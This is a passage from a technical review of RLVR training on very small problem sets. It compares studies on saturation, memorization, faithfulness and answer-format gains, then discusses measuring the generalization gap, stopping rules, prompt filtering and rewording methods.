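| Graph | Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 29 | Quantum Lock | 10.1 | 7.1 |

In mathematics and science, Llama reached its maximum reward much sooner than Qwen and improved less on the tests. The graph results fit this pattern less well, because Llama's reward saturated after 29 steps, yet it gained more than Qwen on Quantum Lock both before and after saturation. On the other puzzle, Largest Island, Qwen gained 19.8 points before saturation and Llama gained 1.8. The graph test has only about 50 puzzles, so neither difference is very certain.

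In mathematics and science, the Qwen models reached nearly the same benchmark accuracy when trained on eight problems as on 2,048. Llama needed at least 512 for what Rahman and colleagues consider meaningful generalization. They also compared the largest and smallest sets at the step where the eight-problem run saturated, and found little difference for seven of the eight combinations of model and subject. For Llama, this comparison at step 55 comes too early to show whether the larger set helps, because a run on 2,048 problems has used each problem fewer than two times by then.

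### Noise and run length

Rahman and colleagues argue that the length of the phase before saturation predicts how well a model generalizes. Part of that link follows from counting only the gain before saturation, since Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had 302 updates in which to improve and Llama had 55. Among the Qwen models, the order on MATH-500 is reversed. Qwen2.5-1.5B saturated sooner than Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B but gained more, probably because it started lower. Its exact gain is uncertain because the main results give 32.1 points and the appendix gives 42.6.

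The residual is biased upward, like any best-checkpoint score. Each MATH-500 score averages 16 answers to each of 500 problems, which leaves a sampling error of roughly 0.4 points. If a run had ten equally good checkpoints after saturation, the highest score would be about 0.6 points too high on average. On AMC, which has 40 problems, the same calculation gives a bias of about 2 points. Qwen's residuals on AMC were 0.6 and 3.3 points, so chance could account for most or all of them.

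The stated formula can't produce Llama's negative residuals, because its range includes the saturation step, where the difference is zero. If the calculation left that step out, the negative values would mean that every later checkpoint did worse on new problems than the one at saturation, while training reward stayed near the maximum. That would be close to overfitting in the strict sense.

These runs were too short to show the late gains that Wang and colleagues found, so Qwen's small residuals don't contradict those gains. Wang and colleagues made eight updates per step, so their runs reached 496 updates at step 62. The 3.4-point late gain in the wind-pressure run took about 11,500 updates. Here, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had only 194 updates left after saturation, and at the same average pace it would gain less than 0.1 points. This conversion is rough because each update in the shorter runs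 used four times as many rollouts, but even a tenfold error would leave the expected gain too small to detect.

### Evidence that Llama memorizes

Rahman and colleagues take fast saturation as a sign of memorization. Part of their evidence comes from training with wrong labels. For a chosen share of 2,048 problems, they replaced the reference answer with the wrong answer the model gave most often in 96 attempts. In mathematics and science, the Qwen models still improved with 70% of the labels wrong, while Llama's test accuracy suffered once half were wrong. Wrong labels generally lowered the training reward, but in Llama's mathematics runs the reward curve was nearly the same regardless of how many labels were wrong.

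This doesn't prove memorization, because the labels were wrong answers that the model already tended to give, as in Zhu and Kang's experiment. On a problem that Llama solves in 3 of 16 attempts, its most common wrong answer may be as frequent as the correct one and just as easy to reinforce.

The study provides more direct evidence by measuring reasoning faithfulness, which is whether the written reasoning supports the final answer, right or wrong. At selected checkpoints, each model wrote 16 responses to each of the eight training problems, and OpenAI's o3 judged each response aligned, partially aligned or misaligned. In mathematics, Llama had a much smaller share of aligned responses among its correct ones than Qwen did, as one would expect if Llama had memorized answers.

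The judge, o3, is the weak point. Rahman and colleagues compared it with two other AI judges on 16 responses. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.75 with one judge and 0.65 with the other. All 16 responses came from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, so this check doesn't cover Llama, and the argument depends on Llama's low scores. In a small manual check, they found what they call fair agreement. If Llama merely skips steps that Qwen writes out, o3 may mark it down for problems it solved.

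The timing of low faithfulness also matters. Rahman and colleagues treat faithfulness as a property a model has before RLVR, one that predicts how training will go. But if Llama's reasoning already supports its answers poorly before training, the low scores don't show that training made it memorize anything. Checking how well its reasoning supports its correct answers to new problems would help, because RLVR has stored no answers to those. Poor support there would point to a general tendency rather than memorization.

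In science and graph problems, the share of aligned responses did not separate the models that generalized well from those that did not, so Rahman and colleagues measured how varied the faithful responses were. The best model ranked first on this measure in all three subjects. But they chose this combined measure after simpler ones had failed, and with so few models, it could fit by chance.

They also report that Llama's responses to the training problems were more varied than Qwen's, and conclude that a lack of exploration does not explain Llama's failure. Their score divides the effective number of strategies, minus one, by the actual number, minus one. It therefore measures how evenly the model uses its strategies and is a poor measure of how many it uses. A model that uses two strategies eight times each gets the maximum score of 1, as does one that uses 16 strategies once each. Llama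 may still explore more than Qwen, but this score can't establish that.

### Preparing Llama differently

The best evidence that a model's starting point matters comes from an experiment by Rahman and colleagues, who prepared the base version of Llama-3.2-3B in four ways. They continued pretraining two versions on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and left the other two as they were. In each pair, they then trained one version on long reasoning traces for 43,500 mathematics problems and the other on only the final solutions to the same problems. Finally, they applied RLVR under three conditions: with eight problems, with 70% wrong labels, and with majority votes instead of reference answers.

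The version with both extra pretraining and reasoning traces improved most under all three conditions. With eight problems, the version trained on reasoning traces without extra pretraining improved modestly, while the versions trained on final solutions did not improve substantially. When 70% of the labels were wrong, neither version without extra pretraining improved meaningfully. Training on reasoning traces also delayed saturation and raised the faithfulness scores.

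So the same architecture can fail or succeed on eight problems depending on its earlier training, but this does not show that faithfulness is the reason. The traces contained nearly four times as much text as the final solutions, and they also teach a model to try ideas and check them. The final solutions could include worked steps too, as the study's example does, so fine-tuning on either can teach reasoning that supports an answer. An experiment to isolate faithfulness would have to vary it between models that start with equal accuracy and similar response lengths.

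The comparison model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, made no meaningful progress with eight problems in this experiment, although it had gained 10.8 points on MATH-500 in the main one. The later runs allowed responses of up to 8,192 tokens instead of 2,048, which may explain the difference.

### One logic puzzle instead of a full set

*Mirage or Method?* offers a simpler predictor: how well the model can do the task before training. The paper calls this model-task alignment and measures it by pass@k. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were trained for 300 steps on one or two mathematics problems, on one or two logic puzzles, and on full training sets. The puzzles came from SynLogic, a collection of 35 puzzle types. The table gives test accuracy in percent, with the range over three tiny sets. The tests marked KOR are parts of KOR-Bench, a reasoning test designed to depend little on prior knowledge.

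| Test | Qwen before | Qwen, 1–2 problems | Qwen, full set | Llama before | Llama, 1–2 problems | Llama, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 40.8 | 58.7–65.2 | 71.0 | 32.5 | 30.3–33.1 | 38.6 |
| KOR Operation | 27.2 | 60.4–69.2 | 82.4 | 60.4 | 69.2–73.6 | 76.0 |
| KOR Counterfactual | 17.2 | 36.8–56.8 | 79.6 | 86.4 | 85.6–88.8 | 88.8 |
| KOR Logic | 8.0 | 3.2–8.0 | 46.4 | 28.8 | 19.2–28.0 | 34.4 |
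| KOR Puzzle | 0.8 | 0.8–2.0 | 16.8 | 2.0 | 1.2–2.8 | 15.6 |
| SynLogic | 1.5 | 0.8–2.4 | 42.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 21.0 |

*Mirage or Method?* counts Qwen as strongly aligned on the first three tests, where training on one or two problems brought large gains. On the last three, it brought almost none, although training on the full set raised Qwen's SynLogic accuracy by 41 points. Reinforcement learning could therefore teach Qwen these puzzles, given enough of them. The line between strong and weak alignment is less clear, because the paper bases it on pass@k curves without stating a cutoff. Qwen and Llama fall on opposite sides of it in mathematics, although their MATH-500 scores before training were only eight points apart.

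In one of the three logic runs, the single training puzzle was so hard that Qwen never solved it. The run therefore had no training signal, and entropy and response length hardly changed in 300 steps. Its failure on SynLogic isn't evidence about whether Qwen can learn from one puzzle. Yet its accuracy on KOR Operation rose from 27.2% to 69.2%, which rewards can't explain. The untrained and trained models may have been tested differently. Until the jump is explained, the other runs' gains on Operation are weak evidence that Qwen learned anything from one puzzle.

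A follow-up used puzzles that did provide a signal. In one, the model sorts words by a changed alphabet. Qwen succeeded in 5 of 16 attempts and Llama in 3. In the other, the model looks for mistakes in a bracket-matching argument, and each model found them in 1 of 16 attempts. Both models soon learned their training puzzle and improved on others of the same type but not on other types, which is better evidence that transfer is narrow.

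In mathematics, by contrast, training on a single geometry problem also improved performance on algebra. Mathematics problems share a good deal of algebra and arithmetic, and nearly all of them require a short boxed answer. Each type of logic puzzle has its own rules and often its own answer format. Either difference could explain why transfer was narrower for logic puzzles, and no experiment has separated the two.

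### How much of the gain is answer format

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how much of a reported gain comes from where models write their answers, by scoring the same saved responses twice. The first score comes from answer-reading programs in public code, most of which check the answer box first, or only there. The second comes from a program that also accepts an answer stated in the text, so a gain that appears only in the first score is due to format.

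Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each pair being a model before and after RLVR, the public programs measured an average gain of 22.5 points on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics. The second program measured a gain of 4.0 points, so format accounted for 82% of the gain measured by the public programs. That share was 77% when AI readers replaced the second program. For a 32-billion-parameter pair from a different training recipe, the format share was only 2%, with a 95% interval from −18.5% to 19.9%.

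In written-answer mathematics, Lyu found almost no format gain with programs that read only the box, because the models already boxed nearly all their readable answers before RLVR. This result doesn't carry over to the smaller models in the tiny-set experiments. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at first boxed only about 60% of its MATH-500 answers. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 3.2% on MATH-500 before training and 43.6% after training on one problem. Lyu excluded that model from the main result because almost all its untrained responses ran to the length limit. Much of its improvement probably came from learning to finish a response, and the two-program method would count that as a real gain because there was no earlier answer to read.

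The results on transfer between subjects show signs of the same effect. After training on eight mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 12.6 points on GPQA-Diamond, a science test with four options per question, and its pass@16 rose by 39.1 points. Random guessing would give a pass@16 of 1 − 0.75¹⁶, or 99%. The untrained model's pass@16 was at most about 61%, so many of its responses probably contained no readable choice. Llama, which already had instruction training, did slightly worse on GPQA-Diamond after the same kind of training.

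Rahman and colleagues didn't train any model with a reward for format alone. In the one-problem study, such a reward raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's MATH-500 score by 29 points, close to the 29.7 points the same model gained before saturation in the eight-problem run. The two studies tested their models under different conditions, so the similarity may be a coincidence. Still, without a format-only control, the 29.7-point gain can't count as evidence of better reasoning.

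As a control, Wang and colleagues trained Llama for ten steps with only the entropy bonus and no reward. Its average on six benchmarks rose from 17.5% to 19.5%, compared with 19.0% after training on one problem and 19.8% after training on the full pool. The differences between these three results are too small to show that the reward added anything.

Low baselines also exaggerate some of the gains. In the one-problem study, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 51.0% on MATH-500 before training and 79.2% after training on the wind-pressure problem, a gain of 28 points. A more careful evaluation by Hochlehnert and colleagues, cited in *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2025), puts the untrained model at 64.3%, which reduces the gain to 15 points. A fair comparison would also need to retest the trained model under the stricter conditions.

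Improvements beyond format can also come from ability the model already had. When Wang and colleagues put the wind-pressure problem and a solution in the prompt of the untrained 7-billion-parameter model, its six-benchmark average rose from 22.4% to 37.4%. Training on the problem raised the average to 40.2%, so the untrained model could already achieve most of that gain with the right prompt. With four standard examples in the prompt instead, the average was 21.7%, so the content or style of the example matters.

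### What separates the conflicting results

Starting ability is the best-supported explanation, because preparing Llama differently changed how it responded to training on eight problems. That experiment covers one model in one subject. The logic-puzzle results agree with it but only show a correlation. It is still unclear which part of the starting point matters. It may be accuracy, faithful reasoning, answer format or a tendency to write longer solutions.

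These experiments fixed the total amount of training, so fewer problems meant more visits to each, which makes the two effects harder to separate. For the Qwen models, raising the visits per problem from about 15 to almost 4,000 made little difference to benchmark accuracy, whereas Tan and colleagues saw clear harm at 100 visits. The results might conflict because Rahman and colleagues kept only problems that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, or because Tan and colleagues tested on problems from the same source as the training problems. Nobody has varied either choice to find out.

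Training on one problem can improve even Llama if the training signal is richer. Wang, Nie and colleagues had stronger models write 600 critiques of attempted solutions to a single problem, then trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to reproduce them. The model's average score rose from 17.5% to 21.7%, while training on 600 correct solutions to one problem lowered it to 15.4%. This suggests that the amount of information per problem can matter more than the number of problems. But the method is supervised learning, and the critiques contain far more mathematics than a reward of 0 or 1, so the result doesn't show that RLVR could extract as much from one problem.

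The effect of exploration has been tested only in part. The entropy bonus increased the late gain in the wind-pressure run. Rahman and colleagues used no such bonus, though they sampled at the higher temperature of 1.0. In the one-problem study, Llama declined early even with the bonus, so encouraging exploration is not enough for every model. It is unknown whether the bonus would have produced late gains in the eight-problem Qwen runs, which would have had to last much longer to show them.

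The measured gain from a single run can depend heavily on the test. After training on eight science problems, Llama gained 11.9 points on GPQA-Diamond before saturation but only 1.8 on SCP-Hard, whose problems come from the training source. The untrained models solved each SCP-Hard problem just once in 16 attempts, so the small gain may partly reflect the problems' difficulty. The eight-problem mathematics runs, like the one-problem runs, had no test from the training source, so their generalization gap is unknown.

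## Noticing and limiting overfitting

Measuring the generalization gap is cheap if the developer plans for it before the run starts.

### What to record during a run

Some problems from the training source have to stay out of training. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) holds out 20% of the questions in each dataset and averages accuracy over five attempts. A random split works if the questions are unrelated. If many of them share a template or a diagram, all the questions that share it should go in the same set. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) trains on questions about 80 causal graphs and uses 200 other graphs each for validation and test questions. The test set stays unused until the run is over.

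Validation should use the same checker, temperature and length limit as training. Otherwise, a difference in these settings can look like a generalization gap or hide one.

Logging reward separately for first visits and revisits also helps. During the first epoch every prompt is new, so training reward is a held-out score. After that, no prompt is new unless the developer has kept some in reserve. If eight of the 128 prompts in each batch come from a reserve, the reward on revisits minus the reward on first visits estimates the gap without extra rollouts. Over 100 steps, this gives 800 first visits. With eight rollouts each and difficulty spread evenly from 0 to 1, the standard error of their average reward is about 1.1 points. A run of 1,000 steps would use up 8,000 reserved prompts, so developers with small datasets have to rely on the validation set. The log should record rewards before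 any filter discards groups, since a filter can remove more new prompts than repeated ones, or the reverse.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) divides the generalization gap into two errors. The first comes from training on only some of the possible prompts and includes overfitting. The second comes from sampling only some of the possible rollouts. Sampling more rollouts reduces only the second error.

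Rising reward and falling accuracy are not enough for a diagnosis. Verma mentions a run in which reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, and advises checking the components of the reward first when this happens.

### A stopping rule for noisy scores

Suppose a model answers 500 validation problems four times each, every 50 training steps. If difficulty is again spread evenly, the randomness of the answers gives each score a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. Averaging the four evaluations in each 200-step block cuts this to about 0.46, and the difference between two blocks has a standard error of 0.65. The choice of problems adds little error to that difference because every checkpoint answers the same ones.

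A reasonable rule is to stop training when two blocks in a row score more than 1.3 points (two standard errors) below the best earlier block while reward on revisits keeps rising. One low block is not enough, because the best block's score was probably partly luck. If reward on revisits is also falling, the developer should look for numerical collapse instead.

| Steps | Reward on revisits (%) | Validation score (%) | Below the best block |
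|---|---|---|---|
| 250–400 | 60.4 | 55.2 | – |
| 450–600 | 67.9 | 57.9 | – |
| 650–800 | 73.2 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| 850–1000 | 77.0 | 57.6 | 0.3 |
| 1050–1200 | 80.5 | 56.2 | 1.7 |
| 1250–1400 | 83.1 | 55.4 | 2.5 |

The run stops at step 1400, and the developer goes back to a checkpoint from steps 450 to 600. The four checkpoints in that range scored 57.2, 58.9, 57.6 and 57.9. These scores are too close to rank, so the last checkpoint is as good a choice as the highest-scoring one.

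If the scores had risen steadily until then, a rule that stops at the first drop would have ended this run at step 550, saving 850 steps without any loss. But on a flat stretch, half of all evaluations are lower than the one before, and a slow rise is hard to tell from a flat stretch. In the wind-pressure run, the benchmark average rose by 3.4 points over the 1,440 steps after saturation, or about 0.47 points per block. At that pace, a rule that stops at the first block without a measured improvement has a 23% chance of stopping at each comparison and at least a 79% chance of stopping within seven blocks. The two-block rule would almost never stop such a run. In the circle run, stopping at step 500 would have given up 9.9 points.

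The two-block rule lets a run continue indefinitely on a plateau, so it needs a limit on total steps. *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) trains for at least 1,000 steps and continues to at most 2,000 if performance is still improving. With 128 training examples, each of its steps is a full epoch.

*Beyond Variance* (2026) stops training only after five consecutive declines in the evaluation score, then uses the best checkpoint. Six independent scores that vary around a constant average will be in descending order only once in 720 times, so false alarms are rare. But noise will usually interrupt a slow decline before it reaches five in a row. The rule is meant to catch irreversible collapse, which is a much larger drop.

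### Stopping early and Bayesian Boundary Gating

Early stopping limits how often the model revisits each prompt, and it saves computing power. In the standard 20-epoch run by Chen and colleagues, stopping at epoch 5 would have kept the gap from growing later, but it would not have made the model more accurate.

They tested early stopping on the variant that gives correct rollouts 0.3 times their usual weight. They also tried skipping updates on problems the model had solved in at least six of eight rollouts. Each cell gives pass@1 and pass@256 in percent.

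| Method | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.5 / 96.2 | 28.5 / 78.5 | 24.4 / 80.9 | 7.4 / 53.3 |
| 20 epochs | 76.5 / 94.4 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 38.9 / 77.9 | 9.7 / 53.3 |
| Stopped at epoch 5 | 74.0 / 96.6 | 36.3 / 77.4 | 36.0 / 79.4 | 9.1 / 53.3 |
| Skipping mostly solved problems | 73.6 / 96.0 | 37.9 / 77.2 | 35.0 / 80.8 | 9.7 / 53.3 |
| Bayesian Boundary Gating | 75.6 / 96.6 | 37.1 / 78.5 | 37.1 / 81.1 | 9.9 / 63.3 |

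On the three larger tests, stopping at epoch 5 lowers pass@1 by 2.2 to 2.9 points and preserves 1.5 to 3.7 points of pass@256. Stopping at that point may work better in practice, because the learning rate here was scheduled to decay over 20 epochs and was still at about 85% of its peak at epoch 5. A run planned for five epochs would have finished at a low rate.

Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG) weights each problem by how much a small increase in its success rate should still raise pass@k, treating all rates as equally likely beforehand. After m successes in n rollouts, this value is

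u(m) = k × ∏ⱼ (n − m + j) / (n + 1 + j), for j from 1 to k − 1

The experiments use k = 16 and n = 8. With no successes, the product is 9/24 and u is 6. u falls to 2.09 after one success, 0.66 after two and 0.19 after three. BBG drops problems with four or more successes because their u is below its cutoff of 0.09.

A problem with no successes gets the largest weight, although ordinary GRPO learns nothing from it. BBG gives all eight failures a negative reward, so the update makes those responses less likely without reinforcing any others. This is risky on mislabelled problems, where some of the "failures" may be correct. BBG also generates rollouts for problems it then drops, and it keeps sampling until 512 remain.

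Only BBG matches or exceeds the untrained model's pass@256 on all four tests. Standard GRPO scores higher on pass@1, with 77.5% on MATH-500 and 39.6% on OlympiadBench. The ten-point gain in pass@256 on AIME 2025 amounts to three more problems solved, and each method was trained once. Stopping at epoch 5 gives most of BBG's benefit on the larger tests with about a quarter of the training. The comparison covers only final scores, so it doesn't show whether BBG narrows the generalization gap.

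### Dropping solved prompts

Skipping groups in which every rollout succeeds saves computation but barely changes the update in plain GRPO. Stricter filters also remove prompts that the model sometimes fails. *ReNCE* (2026), which uses a different training objective, trains only on prompts with at least 50% wrong rollouts and permanently removes any prompt solved more than 80% of the time. It reports that the 50% threshold works significantly better than removing only the groups that give no training signal. After each epoch, *Fathom-DeepResearch* (Singh, Singh and Moturi, 2025) removes prompts with a success rate of 90% or more.

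Filtering prompts does not always help. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, keeping only prompts with more than three successes and more than three failures in 32 rollouts made no significant difference. *RAGEN-2* (2026) favors prompts whose rewards vary most, which lowered performance by 5.0% on FrozenLake, a grid-navigation game. Prompts there differed little in reward variance, so the filter mostly discarded usable data.

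Dropping solved prompts could also remove the source of gains that come after saturation. In the one-problem runs, all the late updates came from a problem that the model solved almost every time. A filter that permanently removes prompts once the model solves them more than 80% or 90% of the time would have removed the only training problem before the late gain began. Nobody appears to have tested this by repeating a long run with and without the filter.

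The closest comparison is by Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*. They sampled 128 responses to each MATH training problem from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, then trained the model on different subsets. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training problems | Number | Accuracy (%) |
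|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40.6 |
| All of MATH | 7,500 | 40.9 |
| Solved 121 to 127 times in 128 | 2,147 | 40.7 |
| Solved at most 120 times | 2,898 | 41.7 |
| New problems, solved about half the time | 2,147 | 44.0 |

Training on nearly solved problems brought almost no gain, and dropping all the solved ones did no visible harm. But the study doesn't reproduce the conditions of the one-problem runs. If its batch size of 160 counts rollouts, each step covered ten problems, and training would have used each nearly solved problem at most about six times in 1,200 steps.

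*Save Your Saturated Data* found more signal in such problems. It trained Qwen3-4B with plain GRPO for two epochs on 4,300 MATH problems that the model had solved in eight of eight attempts. AIME 2025 accuracy rose from 13.1% to 27.4%, and the average on eight benchmarks rose from 35.8% to 38.7%. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B gained only 0.8 points on average. A model may still sometimes fail a problem that it has solved eight times out of eight. With a 95% success rate, it would get all eight attempts right 66% of the time, and its next group of eight would contain a failure 34% of the time. A filter based on one group of rollouts would therefore discard many problems that the model still sometimes fails.

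### New problems and reworded ones

Adding new problems means the model trains on each prompt fewer times, and the resulting updates are more likely to help on other problems. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 2,147 new problems of medium difficulty raised accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 0.3 points for the whole MATH set. Finding problems that have reliable answers and suit the model takes work.

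Kim and colleagues also made old problems harder. They took a wrong response to each nearly solved problem, cut it off at a point from which the model recovered about half the time, and trained the model to continue from there. This reached 44.5%, about the same as training on new problems. Finding the wrong responses and cutoff points took 5.3 billion tokens, which they estimate more efficient sampling could cut to 0.75 billion. Both results are higher final scores and do not include measurements of the generalization gap.

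Rewording a problem changes how the model processes it but keeps the same answer. In *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4-Turbo to write three rewordings of each MATH training problem. Their method, TA-GRPO, samples eight responses to each of the four versions and computes advantages over all 32 together. If the model solves the original every time but fails one rewording twice, the rewards differ within the group, which provides a training signal. The update treats every response as an answer to the original wording.

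The table gives average pass@32, in percent, on four competition benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | *DAPO* | TA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 53.5 | 54.6 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 60.8 | 61.7 | 66.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 27.3 | 27.9 | 31.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 42.1 | 43.2 | 48.4 |

Part of this advantage comes from the larger groups. At a success rate of 95%, a group of eight responses contains both correct and incorrect ones 34% of the time, and a group of 32 does 81% of the time, even without rewording. When GRPO and *DAPO* also got 32 responses per problem, TA-GRPO's lead for Qwen3-4B was 6.9 points on AIME 2024 and 2.1 on AIME 2025, tests with 30 problems each. Training with TA-GRPO took about four times as long as with ordinary GRPO.

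Le and colleagues also report that TA-GRPO matches baselines trained on up to 2.5 times as much data. If those baselines also ran for two epochs, they probably used less compute than TA-GRPO. So rewording problems reduces the number that must be collected, but not necessarily the compute needed for training.

These runs lasted only two epochs, too few to show whether rewording delays overfitting. Le and colleagues prove a bound on the difference between training and test success but do not measure the difference itself. The bound is finite only if every test question could also occur in training. Rewording the problems in a fixed training set does not add the held-out problems to it, so the bound does not cover overfitting to particular prompts.

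In *Save Your Saturated Data*, rewording solved problems without other changes lowered the average score relative to plain GRPO, by 1.5 points on Qwen3-1.7B and 1.4 points on Qwen3-4B. TA-GRPO may have had a different outcome because it pools responses, and Le and colleagues attribute about half of their gain to this pooling.

### MIXED-CUTS

MIXED-CUTS, the sampling method of Liang and colleagues, encourages exploration by varying the rollouts for a prompt more. It uses ordinary sampling for eight of 16 rollouts. In the other eight, after the first five tokens, it takes the five most likely next tokens, discards any with a probability below 3%, and picks one of the rest with equal probability. If the probabilities are 0.80, 0.12, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, each of the first three tokens has a one-in-three chance of being picked. Some of these rollouts fail, which restores a training signal on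 prompts that the model otherwise always solves.

When Qwen3-4B was trained on MATH, MIXED-CUTS reached 41.7% pass@1 on AIME 2025, compared with 26.6% for GRPO. Its pass@16 was also higher, at 71.9% compared with 57.9%. For Qwen3-1.7B, pass@1 was 28.1% with MIXED-CUTS and 22.8% with GRPO. The advantage nearly disappeared when Qwen3-4B was trained on the harder *DAPO* problems, with MIXED-CUTS reaching 56.0% and GRPO 54.1%. Training with plain GRPO on harder problems therefore worked much better than training with MIXED-CUTS on MATH.

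*Save Your Saturated Data* retested MIXED-CUTS using only problems the model had solved in all eight attempts. Across eight benchmarks, the method beat GRPO by 2.0 points on Qwen3-1.7B but lost by 2.0 on Qwen3-4B and by 7.6 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On Qwen3-4B, it scored 10.7% on AIME 2025, compared with 41.7% in the original experiment. The retest also used smaller groups than the original, and either this or the restriction to solved problems could have affected the results, but the method doesn't work in every setting.

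Asking the model to write two deliberately wrong solutions per group worked more consistently in the same study. This beat GRPO by 2.6 points on Qwen3-1.7B, 2.5 on Qwen3-4B and 0.7 on Llama. Changing only the final answer of a correct solution instead left Qwen3-4B's average 5.4 points below GRPO's, probably because the update penalized sound reasoning.

Both studies compare final benchmark scores, so neither shows a smaller generalization gap. Researchers can't calculate the gap for a MIXED-CUTS run directly from its training reward, because half of the rollouts use a different sampling rule from the test responses. To measure it, they would need to have the model answer the training prompts again with ordinary sampling.
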